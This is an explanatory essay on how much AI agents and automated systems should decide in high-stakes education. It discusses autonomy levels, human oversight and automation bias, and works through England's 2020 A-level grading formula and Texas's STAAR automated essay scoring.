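# How much AI agents should be allowed to decide in education when the stakes are high

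## Which decisions are at stake and how much an AI can decide

Schools, exam boards and universities use software to make or prepare many decisions about students. It picks exercises, marks essays, estimates who may fail, sorts applicants and places students in courses. Some of this software does sums that a clerk could do by hand, and some runs on large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. The practice is older than the present wave of AI. *AI Agents in Higher Education* (Burley, 2025) cites a 2012 survey in which 93% of four-year institutions already had an "early alert" system to flag students at risk of failing. Institutions have to settle how much the software may decide alone for each kind of decision.

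### One student's year

Ruth is a hypothetical 14-year-old student. In September her maths class starts using a tutoring program that chooses her next exercise after each answer. In November software marks her history essay. In February a model flags her as at risk of failing the year. In June another system places her in next year's standard maths course rather than the advanced one.

The stakes of each decision depend on its consequences, how easily someone can undo it, and whether Ruth can challenge it. A badly chosen exercise wastes a few minutes, and the next choice can correct it. The essay mark matters little if the essay was practice, but a good deal if it makes up a quarter of her final grade. The flag is harder to classify because its effect depends on what people do with it. A counsellor may ring home and offer help, or teachers may quietly expect less of her. The placement is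 the most serious decision because without advanced maths she may not qualify for an engineering degree four years later, and moving up mid-year means catching up on everything the other class has done.

A high-stakes decision is one that changes a student's opportunities and is hard to reverse, such as a final grade, a course placement, an admission or a misconduct finding. An appeal is how a student seeks an explanation, a review and a different outcome after the decision. A good appeal process lowers the stakes, but only if it works in time. A student who is kept out of a course in September and wins her appeal in November has already missed two months of it. Students also can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

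The choice of a single maths exercise has low stakes, but at twelve exercises a day over 150 school days, the program makes 1,800 such choices for Ruth in a year. It makes them all by the same teaching policy, which is a rule, often learned from data, for choosing the next teaching action based on the program's data about a student. Suppose the policy is slightly cautious and selects an easier problem whenever the program has little data on her. Each choice is defensible, but by June she has hardly seen the harder material, she does badly on it in the placement test, and the standard course looks right for her. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) warn that a system that optimises for predicted success may steer some learners towards "safer" pathways and away from advanced tracks. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but it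 gives a school reason to weigh the stakes of the whole policy as well as those of each exercise.

### Formulas, models, chatbots and agents

Ruth's school could place her by a fixed formula that counts the exam for 60% and coursework for 40%, and puts anyone who scores above 70 in the advanced course. People wrote that rule, and anyone who has the marks can check the result. With a predictive model, a program sets the weights by fitting them to the records of earlier students, so that the model's outputs come as close as possible to what happened to those students. It then applies the weights to Ruth's record and produces a probability, say 0.35 that she fails the year. That number describes students whose records resembled hers, and somebody still has to choose the probability at which the school acts.

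A chatbot replies to messages with text. It can draft comments on Ruth's essay, but her record doesn't change until someone copies a mark into it. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions, such as writing to a gradebook, as well as produce text. If asked to get the history essays marked by Friday, it may open the submissions, mark them, enter the marks and write to the students who handed nothing in. Both can use the same language model, and the difference lies largely in the tools that people connect to it. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes education as moving from reactive chatbots to goal-directed agents. Burley, looking at universities in 2025, found only prototypes and small-scale cases of truly autonomous systems. One of his examples of partial autonomy is Pounce, a Georgia State University chatbot that answers most questions about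 enrolment and financial aid and passes the rest to staff.

Autonomy means the extent to which a system's output takes effect without a person deciding on it. It doesn't depend on how capable the system is. Even a simple formula has high autonomy if its result goes straight onto the timetable, while an agent that must ask a teacher before each step has little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from capability and treats it as a design decision. It contrasts an agent that has only a calculator but may run all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback.

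In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a procedure for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets a ceiling. They then decide how far below that ceiling it must stay, based on impact, reversibility and accountability. Read strictly, the procedure lets the simplest systems run only when a person calls on them, so a formula that fills in timetables unattended would exceed its limit.

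### From advice to unreviewed action

Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. In a chapter for the OECD (2021), Inge Molenaar adapted the car industry's levels of self-driving to classrooms. At level 0 the teacher runs everything. At level 1 the software provides information, such as a dashboard of which students got which problems wrong, and the teacher decides how to respond. At level 2 the teacher hands over particular tasks but monitors throughout, as with Snappet, which selects problems for each student. At level 3 the software does more, and her example, Cognitive Tutor, both selects problems and comments on each step of a solution. Software at this level has to detect when it cannot handle a situation and alert the teacher, for instance when a student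 progresses more slowly than expected. At level 4 a program such as MathSpring organises the learning within one subject and needs no routine monitoring. Level 5 would involve no teacher, and Molenaar writes that full automation may never be appropriate in education.

Her scale suits the tutoring program better than the course allocation, because a teacher can take over from the software halfway through a lesson, but nobody can take over halfway through an allocation.

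Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and switch the agent off. The approver level is less cautious than its name suggests, because the agent does nearly all the work by itself and, as Feng and colleagues concede, it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver level for work with many smaller choices.

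For a decision about a student, a good deal turns on what happens between the system's output and the record. Ruth's essay mark could go through any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens to the mark | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software suggests a mark; only the teacher's own mark counts | Reads and marks every essay |
| Prior approval | Nothing takes effect until the teacher accepts it | Accepts or changes every mark |
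| Confidence routing | The mark takes effect unless the software's own measure of certainty falls below a set threshold | Marks the essays below the threshold |
| Monitoring | Every mark takes effect at once | Checks a sample or watches for problems |
| Unreviewed action | Every mark takes effect at once | Nothing, unless a student appeals |

An override, which lets a person replace the system's decision in a particular case, can be added to any of them, but it is of little use if that person never checks the system's decisions.

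Institutions can move down this table as a system improves. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public body whose software sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve each item, but as the classifier became more accurate, they dropped that step and sent the expert only the low-confidence items. Someone who receives a misdirected document can notice the mistake, whereas a student who receives a wrong mark may accept it as correct.

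A single ordered scale of autonomy can't describe a whole system, either. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) object that such a scale lacks context and ignores differences between functions. Ruth's tutoring program might choose exercises without review but still need her teacher's consent to move her to a new unit. Borchers and colleagues therefore consider one decision at a time. Their Agency Allocation Framework treats a learner's agency as a question of who has the authority to initiate, veto or override an action. They demonstrate its five steps on what a student does when she gets stuck on a problem.

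First, the analyst names the decision, which is whether Ruth asks for a hint, tries again or gives up. Second, the analyst lists everyone with a say in it. Ruth clicks, but the program determines when hints are available, and the school may limit their use. Third, the analyst describes the "choice architecture", the way the screen arranges the options. A program that shows a hint automatically after repeated errors leaves less of the decision to Ruth than one that waits for her to ask. Fourth, the analyst sets out the evidence and who is responsible for the result. Logs record each hint but not whether Ruth felt free to refuse it, and heavy use may mean that she is gaming the program, that it is helping her, or that it is influencing her choices too much. Finally, the analyst sets the period over which to judge, because hints may cut errors within one task but, over a year, leave Ruth with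 little practice at judging when she needs help.

For the June placement, the same steps lead to different people: the maths department that set the criteria, the company that built the system, a counsellor who may or may not have a veto, and Ruth's parents. The placement has to be judged over years.

Giving learners more authority does not always improve their learning. Borchers and colleagues report an experiment by Xie and others that varied how much choice and information learners had in a self-directed Python programming course. Learners with more of both were more engaged and motivated, but their results were no better. The experimenters attributed this to the extra burden of making decisions.

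### Four conditions for meaningful human control

An institution can put a person into the process and still leave nobody in control. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report on a workshop of researchers in Germany and give four conditions for meaningful human oversight, which they take from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues:

1. People set bounds on where the system operates in morally sensitive areas. A school might let it suggest courses but bar it from misconduct cases.
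2. People and the system work with compatible representations of the task. If the software scores length and vocabulary while the teacher looks for a good argument, their agreement on a mark is partly luck.
3. A person's responsibility matches that person's actual capacity for control.
4. Clear links connect what the system does to decisions by people, and in the original version those people must be aware of their moral responsibility.

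Schools could easily give teachers too little time to check an AI's marking. A teacher with 150 machine-marked essays to approve in two and a half hours has one minute for each. Once she signs, she is formally responsible for the marks. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a term from the literature on medical AI that fits her position, the "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a failure inside an opaque system.

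Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring scenario that a university could copy for its applicants. Software scores video interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, the employer sets a pass mark, and the system automatically lists the successful candidates. Neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores. Choosing the pass mark is a human decision, but nobody could tell a rejected candidate what counted against her. Viberg and colleagues call oversight necessary but insufficient, and note that pressure to cut costs gives institutions a motive to automate fully.

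### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit on what a system may decide or do. Institutions can set one in several ways, some of which Safin and Balta catalogue for agents:

- A rule reserves a decision for people, whatever the software could do.
- A permission fixes which tools and records the system can reach, for instance read-only access to the gradebook.
- A fence inside a tool rejects a forbidden action, such as a change to a final grade, even if the model attempts it.
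- Staging keeps whatever the system writes as a draft until a person makes it final.
- A prompt instructs a language model how to behave, for instance not to give away answers.
- A mathematical condition admits a new teaching policy only if, say, the chance that it does worse than the present one stays below a set figure.
- A required human step, such as prior approval or confidence routing, puts a person between the output and its effect.

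A prompt is a weaker limit than a fence because it binds only as far as the model follows it. Safin and Balta stress that a fence works regardless of the model's behaviour. They also point out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A head teacher's approval doesn't make a rejection letter easier to take back, but staging does because the letter hasn't been sent yet.

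Regulators have begun to sort AI actions by risk, and European law already counts education among the high-risk settings for AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the case studies in IMDA's May 2026 update go further and bar the agent from the highest-risk tier of actions.

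### Arguments for tight and for loose limits

Much of the case for tight limits is that an AI system can repeat the same error across many schools. A teacher who misjudges essays with traces of dialect harms her own classes, but a marking program with the same fault harms students in the same way in every school that bought it, with no second marker to disagree. Another concern with agents, raised by Feng and colleagues, is that simple mistakes can compound over many steps when no user intervenes.

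Software also works only from what is in the record. Suppose Ruth's attendance fell in January because she was looking after her mother. Her form teacher knows this, but the model has data only on her absences.

Someone also has to be accountable for the outcome. Borchers and colleagues consider a student who follows a recommended path that later closes off courses. They ask whether she chose it, the model shaped her choice, the designer restricted the alternatives, or the institution's policy defined them. Requiring a named teacher to make the decision settles who is responsible, provided that the teacher has real control. That teacher can also give Ruth a reason. A student who loses an opportunity has a claim to know why, so that she can contest the decision or do better next time. Telling her "your score was below the threshold" doesn't help her do either.

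People who favour looser limits reply that human markers get tired and are inconsistent. Two teachers may give the same essay different marks, one teacher may mark it differently on Monday and on Friday, and some will mark down a student they dislike. A program can at least apply one standard, and an auditor can run it on ten thousand essays to look for bias. The employer in the hiring scenario similarly expects software to reduce discrimination as well as costs. But consistency helps only if the standard is good, and that employer's software was trained on interviews with existing staff and their performance reviews, so its scores could reproduce any bias in the reviews.

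Review also takes staff time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that it delays decisions. Prior approval is hardly possible for the tutoring program, because Ruth and the other students in the room need their next exercise within seconds. A school that insisted on it would probably end up giving everyone the same worksheet, and would lose the individual tailoring it bought the program for. Molenaar argues that teachers who hand over such tasks can spend the time on students who need extra instruction. Viberg and colleagues acknowledge that automating certain tasks, even without oversight, can increase people's agency by freeing them for other work. Participants in their workshop worried that rigid constraints might standardise education. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long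 chains of them. It recommends that organisations match review to risk and reversibility, and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

One problem with that last recommendation is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA describing it as over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past". So the track record that would justify lighter review also makes reviewers careless. If teachers approve marks without checking them, prior approval takes up their time and delays the results but changes few of them. Experiments can measure how often markers do this.

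Even if human reviewers often rubber-stamp the software's decisions, that doesn't by itself justify letting the software decide more. In a 2022 paper quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be mainly responsible for oversight. Someone who thinks the reviewer is a rubber stamp can drop the review as useless, or can take the decision away from the software on the grounds that only the review made its use acceptable.

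## England's 2020 exam grades, set by a formula

In August 2020 a formula set most A-level grades in England, and no teacher could override it. The formula had very high autonomy, although it was a statistical model and not an AI agent. Anyone with a spreadsheet and the right records could have reproduced most of its calculations for a single school.

A levels are exams that students in England usually take at 18, most often in three subjects, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. GCSEs come two years earlier. In March 2020 the government cancelled both because of Covid-19. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then had to oversee the grading of 718,276 A-level entries without exam scripts.

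### Why Ofqual adjusted the teachers' grades

Ofqual asked each school for the grade that every student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students within each grade. It trusted the rankings more because people find it easier to compare two students than to judge one against an abstract standard, as it explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). A teacher who puts every student one grade too high still has them in the right order. In the earlier research that Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates were correct, a third were too high and a sixth were too low.

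For the 2020 grades, almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Across the country, such predictions would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%.

Ofqual was also worried about differences between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a student with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to an equally good student with a generous teacher. Exam boards normally deal with this by checking samples of the coursework that teachers mark. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had also instructed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years as far as possible.

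### How the model produced a grade

For each A-level subject at each school, the main steps were these:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and work out what share of its students got each grade or better.
2. Sort students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE grade, and record how each band went on to do in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, against 9.2% of the second band.
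3. Use that national pattern to predict results for the school's earlier students, and then for this year's students. The gap between the two predictions indicates how much stronger or weaker this year's class is.
4. Shift the school's past results by that gap, and by less if some students have no GCSE record on file.
5. Put this year's students in the teachers' rank order and give out grades from the top, so as to match the shifted distribution as closely as possible.

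Steps 1 to 4 come down to one line in Ofqual's report:

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

Here $P_{kj}$ is the share of students at school $j$ who should get grade $k$ or better, and $c_{kj}$ is the share of the school's past students who did. The share predicted from the national pattern is $p_{kj}$ for those past students and $q_{kj}$ for this year's students. The boards calculated the proportion of students with a matched GCSE record separately for past students and this year's students, and $r_j$ is the lower of the two.

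The formula doesn't include the grades that teachers submitted. It uses only the difference between $q$ and $p$, so a school that used to do better or worse than the national pattern keeps that advantage or shortfall.

### A class of twenty

In this invented example, a school has 20 students taking A-level chemistry. It entered 60 over the previous three years, and none got an A*. The exam boards have GCSE records for 57 of the 60 and 18 of the 20, so $r$ is 0.9. This year's class did better at GCSE than the earlier ones.

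| Grade or better | Past results ($c$) | Predicted for past students ($p$) | Predicted for this year ($q$) | Result ($P$) | Ranks receiving this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0.9% | none |
| A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 9.5% | 1–2 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 40% | 34.0% | 3–7 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 70% | 69.0% | 8–14 |
| D | 85% | 85% | 90% | 89.5% | 15–18 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.9% | 19 |
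| Ungraded | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

For grade A, the formula gives 5% + 0.9 × (15% − 10%) = 9.5%. That is 1.9 students out of 20, so two students get an A. For A*, it gives 0% + 0.9 × (3% − 2%) = 0.9%, which is 0.18 students, so nobody gets an A*.

Hannah is ranked first. Her GCSE results put her in the top national band and her teachers gave her an A*, but the model gives her an A. With Ofqual's example figures, her GCSE record would add only about 0.36 of an A* to the prediction for the whole class. Her two years of chemistry count only through her rank, which would be the same whether she was slightly ahead of the next student or the best chemist the school had ever taught.

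The student ranked twentieth has to fail, because the formula leaves 4.1% of the class ungraded, which rounds to one person. Nationally, teachers had expected only 0.3% of entries to fail.

To bring the national totals into line, the exam boards then gave each student an invented mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the grade boundaries for the whole country. Ofqual's equation gives Hannah a mark of about 581, and an A* starts at 600. She would get her A* only if the boards lowered the national boundary by about 19 marks, for reasons unrelated to her performance in chemistry.

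### The exception for small classes

Three or four students' results say little about what the next three or four will do, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the past years, an average that stays low if either number is low:

$$\bar{n} = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{this year}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past years}}}\right)^{-1}$$

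The teachers' grade distribution stood if the harmonic mean was below 5, and the formula alone decided the distribution if it was above 15. Between 5 and 15, the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily from 100% to 0%. A class of six at a school that had entered 30 students over the past three years had a harmonic mean of 10, so the teachers' grades and the formula counted equally. Hannah's class of 20, at a school that had entered 60, had a harmonic mean of 30, so the formula alone decided its distribution. If a school's classes stayed the same size each year, the teachers' distribution stood for classes of three or fewer, and the formula alone decided it for classes of eleven or more.

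Teachers' grades were mostly generous, so students in classes small enough to keep them benefited. The benefit varied widely by subject. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had classes that small, and the share of students at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, 8.3% of schools did, and the share was 0.5 points higher.

Ofqual expected this. It could have offset the generosity by lowering everyone else's grades, but decided this would be unfair to students in larger classes. That was probably the better choice, but it meant that Hannah got an A when she would have kept her A* in a class of three.

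Small classes are more common at independent schools, which charge fees. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. However, independent schools started from 43.9% and comprehensives from 19.8%, so both rose by about a tenth of their 2019 level. The colleges had the smallest rise in both percentage points and relative terms.

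None of this shows that the model marked students down for being poor. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the cuts to the grades teachers submitted were similar across social groups. They were larger for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades.

### What Ofqual's accuracy tests measured

The model left 58.7% of teachers' A-level grades unchanged and raised 2.2%. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, about 280,000 grades in total. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But that figure measures agreement with the teachers, whom Ofqual thought too generous, so it is weak evidence that the grades were right.

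Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years and comparing its predictions with the grades students got. It tried 11 versions of three basic methods and judged them mainly by how often they predicted the exact grade. The method it chose did well on that measure, and its effects varied least with the social make-up of schools. The headline result was that more than 90% of predictions fell within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. By this looser standard, predicting an A or a C for a student who earned a B counted as a success, although a one-grade difference is often enough to lose a university place.

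Ofqual reasonably replied that ordinary marking isn't exact either. The model got grades exactly right roughly as often as a normal marker's grade matches the one a senior examiner would give. But Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so its tests ranked students by their actual exam results, an advantage the real calculation lacked. The comparison with marking therefore holds only if teachers ranked their students correctly in 2020, as Ofqual acknowledged, but nobody could check whether they did.

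Judging a grade by the method's average accuracy has a more basic problem. Suppose one student in 200 at Hannah's school would earn an A*, or one every ten years. A model that never predicts an A* there would be right about 199 of those students, or 99.5%, and wrong about the only one who deserved an A*. Ofqual described the model's errors as unbiased. That can be true on average across many schools even when it is known in advance that any error in the grade of a student like Hannah will be downward. At a school with a record of A*s, the error can be upward, and the student ranked first in a weak year may get an A* without deserving it.

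The model also made schools' results look steadier than they are. When Ofqual tested it on GCSE English language, the results it produced for schools changed less from year to year than actual results had between 2018 and 2019. Ofqual found this reassuring because it meant gaps between social groups were unlikely to widen. But some of the missing variation would have come from classes that did unusually well.

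The formula made no allowance for schools that were improving. Ofqual found from GCSE results that only 0.8% of schools had beaten the average national change in both 2015 and 2016, so it judged such trends too unreliable to project. This was sensible for forecasting results across schools in general, but it disadvantaged students at the few schools that really were improving.

### Four days from results to withdrawal

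Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. A student who thought a grade was wrong had to ask her school to appeal for her. To protect teachers from pressure, Ofqual had told schools not to disclose to students the grades and rankings they had submitted, so she might not have known what to challenge. Ofqual had also committed to leaving the schools' rankings unchanged.

The day before results came out, Williamson had promised that students could also appeal using a valid mock exam result, but he did not say what made a mock valid. Ofqual set eight conditions on 15 August and suspended them within hours. Students could still sit a real exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that term.

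The system relied heavily on appeals to correct wrong grades. The Guardian later reported that OCR, one of the exam boards, had warned Williamson about rogue results, and that Ofqual had assured him appeals would correct the few there were. OCR said there were more than a few and that they formed patterns, such as when a good class followed a weak one.

Scotland withdrew its own adjusted grades on 11 August. In England, Ofqual and Williamson dropped the calculated grades on 17 August, after protests and the first steps towards court action. Students got the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). GCSE students got the same terms a few days later, so they were never given the calculated grades alone. The International Baccalaureate, a separate qualification, also calculated its grades that summer, and Norway's data protection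 authority took action over them.

### What happened with the teachers' grades

Ofqual had correctly forecast grade inflation. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 37.7%, the largest annual rise in at least 20 years. Under the model it would have been 27.6%. Some 15,000 students who had missed the conditions of their first-choice university now met them, and Durham University, short of places, offered money and a choice of accommodation to students willing to wait a year. Students graded in 2019 and applying for the same courses or jobs had lower grades for what may have been the same standard of work.

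The reversal also left the differences between generous and strict schools in place. Taking the higher of the two grades helped students with strict teachers only if the model's grade was higher, which was the case for just 2.2% of entries. So few schools may have been strict, at least compared with their own past results, but there was still a difference between schools that graded honestly and those that graded optimistically.

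I would not conclude from this that the model was the fairer option.

The two methods harmed different people. Inflated grades did a little harm to many universities, employers and students in neighbouring years, while a wrongly lowered grade could mean that one student lost her university place. Ofqual had written that under-grading many students would have "far more significant consequences" than over-grading them, before it decided to hold results close to those of earlier years.

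The day after results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked for an independent review of the models used across the UK. The Office for Statistics Regulation published its review as *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, and found that all four nations had used broadly similar methods. It was also concerned that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a public backlash.

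### The goal, the evidence and the missing override

A more accurate formula would not have solved the problem with the goal, which was to keep national results steady. Exam boards also use predictions for this in a normal year, but students' exam answers determine who gets the top grades and at which schools. In 2020 Ofqual applied the prediction to each class, so a limit meant to protect the value of A levels nationally also limited the grades Hannah's class could get. Ministers and Ofqual chose the goal, and 54% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with giving the statistics more weight than the teachers' grades.

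The lack of individual evidence was harder to avoid. Ofqual could have predicted each grade from the student's own GCSE results, but in its example even students in the top GCSE band were more likely to miss an A* than to get one. Some students had finished coursework, but the exam boards had not checked it against a common standard. Ofqual's current rules require the marker to be a person even when AI is used, but such a rule would have done little for Hannah in 2020 because there was no exam paper to mark.

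An override could have helped some students even if the goal and the formula had stayed the same. Teachers supplied the rankings in June, and after that nobody who knew a student had any say in her grade. The boards could have held back every grade where the model and the teacher differed by two or more, and asked an examiner to look at whatever work the student had done. At A level, that was about 25,000 grades. This review would not have covered Hannah, whose grade fell by only one. Ofqual could not have let each school overrule the formula as it liked, since most would presumably have gone back to the grades they first submitted. Someone outside the school would have had to decide, with time to read coursework and mock papers between early June and 13 August.

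## Essay scoring in Texas, with some answers sent to people

Texas collects millions of written answers every spring. Since December 2023, a computer program has set the final score on most of them, and people have scored the rest. The program is a predictive model, not an AI agent, because it can only take in an answer and output a score.

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from grade 3, at about age eight, through high school. The state redesigned the test in 2023 with six to seven times as many written questions, The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024. Every reading test now includes an essay. The Texas Education Agency, which runs STAAR, hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when the scoring program would score every answer first. The agency estimated that this would save $15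 million to $20 million a year. Texas students take more than three million reading tests a year, so that is at most about $6 a test.

### How the program scores an essay

Human readers give an essay 0 to 3 points for its ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. Two people score each essay, and the state adds their scores, so the top score is 10. The program, which the agency calls an automated scoring engine, imitates this process. According to the Tribune, the agency developed it from 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring.

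Cambium Assessment, which built the scoring engine, explains how it works in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine measures an essay's spelling, grammar, paragraphing, sentence variety and meaning. It then uses two models for ideas and two for conventions. In each pair, one model is fitted to the first reader's scores and the other to the second reader's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine outputs the most probable total.

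Suppose the first model gives an essay's conventions a 10% chance of scoring 0, 60% of scoring 1 and 30% of scoring 2, while the second gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The probability of a total of 2 is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 39%. The engine outputs 2 out of 4 because it is the most likely total, although a total of 3 has a probability of 33%.

Agency officials stress that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next. But in spring 2024 Cambium refit all the models once, a few days after testing closed, using answers that people had scored that spring. It then rescored everything with the new models. For the essay in English II, a high-school test, Cambium had 2,515 human-scored essays and set some aside to check the result.

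### Which answers go to a person

The agency promised in its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) that at least a quarter of answers would go to human scorers. In spring 2024, human scorers received 28.2% of 9.7 million reading answers. The share was slightly higher for essays than for short answers, which are worth one or two points.

| Route | Which answers | Essays | Short answers | Final score |
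|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | A random sample | 9.0% | 9.8% | Human |
| Code for an unusual answer | Mostly unfamiliar words, or an odd pattern of engine scores | 3.7% | 1.6% | Human expert |
| Low confidence | Lowest tenth on the engine's measure of certainty | 16.5% | 16.3% | Human |
| Automatic zero | Blank, a refusal, too short, mostly copied or mostly Spanish | about 10% | about 2% | Engine |
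| No review | Everything else | about 61% | about 70% | Engine |

The low-confidence route uses the confidence routing described in the first section. Cambium measures confidence with another model, which uses the pattern of the engine's outputs to predict whether its score will match the final human score. Answers with confidence below the 10th percentile go to a person. The share in the table is above 10% because the original and refitted models each flagged about a tenth of the answers, and the two sets only partly overlapped.

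When an answer goes to a person by any of the three routes, the human score replaces the engine's. The readers don't see the engine's score, so they can't defer to it, which removes the usual source of automation bias.

The automatic zeros get no such check. The agency wrote in a letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), that answers with just a few words, or with mostly duplicated or copied text, went to human scorers. In the spring 2024 study, such answers got a zero without a person seeing them, so the practice may have changed between the two tests. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays got an automatic zero, most of them because they had eight words or fewer. A human reader would presumably have given most of these a zero too.

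### How well the engine matched human readers

Cambium judged its own engine, using criteria from published research on automated scoring. For short answers, the engine had to match the human score nearly as often as two people matched each other, with a shortfall of no more than 5.25 percentage points. The average engine score also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. Another criterion was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

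$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that a person scored $i$ and the engine scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Total essay scores needed a kappa of at least 0.7.

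On the random sample, every question met the criteria. The engine matched the human score on 87.1% of short answers on average, while two human scorers matched each other on 84.8%. Some of these answers were also used to refit the models, which could inflate the engine's match rate, but the rate was similar (87.8%) on answers that Cambium had held back.

Essays were harder for the engine to score. Two readers' scores for ideas add up to a total between 0 and 6, and the engine matched that total exactly on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade level. It was off by more than one point on 7% to 13%. Kappa was still between 0.86 and 0.92 because most gaps were small. But agreement with human readers is a low standard here, since the two readers gave different scores for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays.

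Cambium also broke the results down for girls and boys; Black, Latino and White students; students from poorer families; and English learners. Average engine and human scores were close in every group. One English II short-answer question failed the agreement criterion for boys and for English learners. Among English learners, the engine matched people 5.8 percentage points less often than people matched each other. Cambium didn't report separate results for students with disabilities. Close averages can also hide errors that cancel out.

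### Why poor results on uncertain answers support the routing

The engine did badly on the low-confidence answers. Its agreement with people on short answers fell to 72.5%, below the 78.9% agreement between two people, and most questions failed the criteria. On the English II essay, it matched the human total for conventions on 27.4% of low-confidence essays, compared with 58.8% in the random sample.

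These results support the routing. The engine matched people less often on the answers sent for review than on the rest, so its measure of certainty was a better way to choose them than picking at random. People also agreed with each other less on these answers, so sending a hard answer to a person makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An invented example shows how much routing can gain. An engine scores 1,000 answers and gets 20% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. Among the 250 answers with the lowest certainty it gets 40% wrong, which is 100 errors. If people review those 250, the other 750 contain the remaining 100 errors, or 13.3%. If people review a random 250 instead, they find only about 50 errors, and the other 750 contain 150, which is still 20%. In general, with an overall error rate $e$, a reviewed share $q$ and an error rate $e_q$ within that share, the error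 rate among unreviewed answers is

$$e_{\text{rest}} = \frac{e - q\,e_q}{1 - q}$$

When $e_q$ equals $e$, the certainty measure doesn't help and the formula gives $e$. Reviewers have the same workload whether answers are routed to them by certainty or at random. If they correct every error they see, 100 of 1,000 scores are still wrong with routing by certainty, compared with 150 with random selection.

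A rough version of this calculation for the Texas short answers suggests the engine would match a human reader on about 90% of those it scored without review. Some of the mismatches would be the reader's mistakes.

### Errors that routing doesn't catch

The 100 errors left in the example are all on answers the engine scored with high certainty. A student might write her essay as a letter from one of the characters, using ordinary words and a good argument unlike any in the training essays. Both models could assign a high probability to a low score. The certainty model works from their outputs, so it would probably rate the score as safe, and no person would read the essay.

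Kevin Brown, who heads the state's association of school administrators, told the Tribune in 2024 that he doubted computers would reward originality as human graders had. Agency officials replied that the engine passes unfamiliar language to people, so that it doesn't penalise students who answer differently. But in spring 2024 human experts scored between 97% and 100% of the answers flagged for unfamiliar words as zero, depending on the question. Cambium suggested that the state could stop sending these answers to people.

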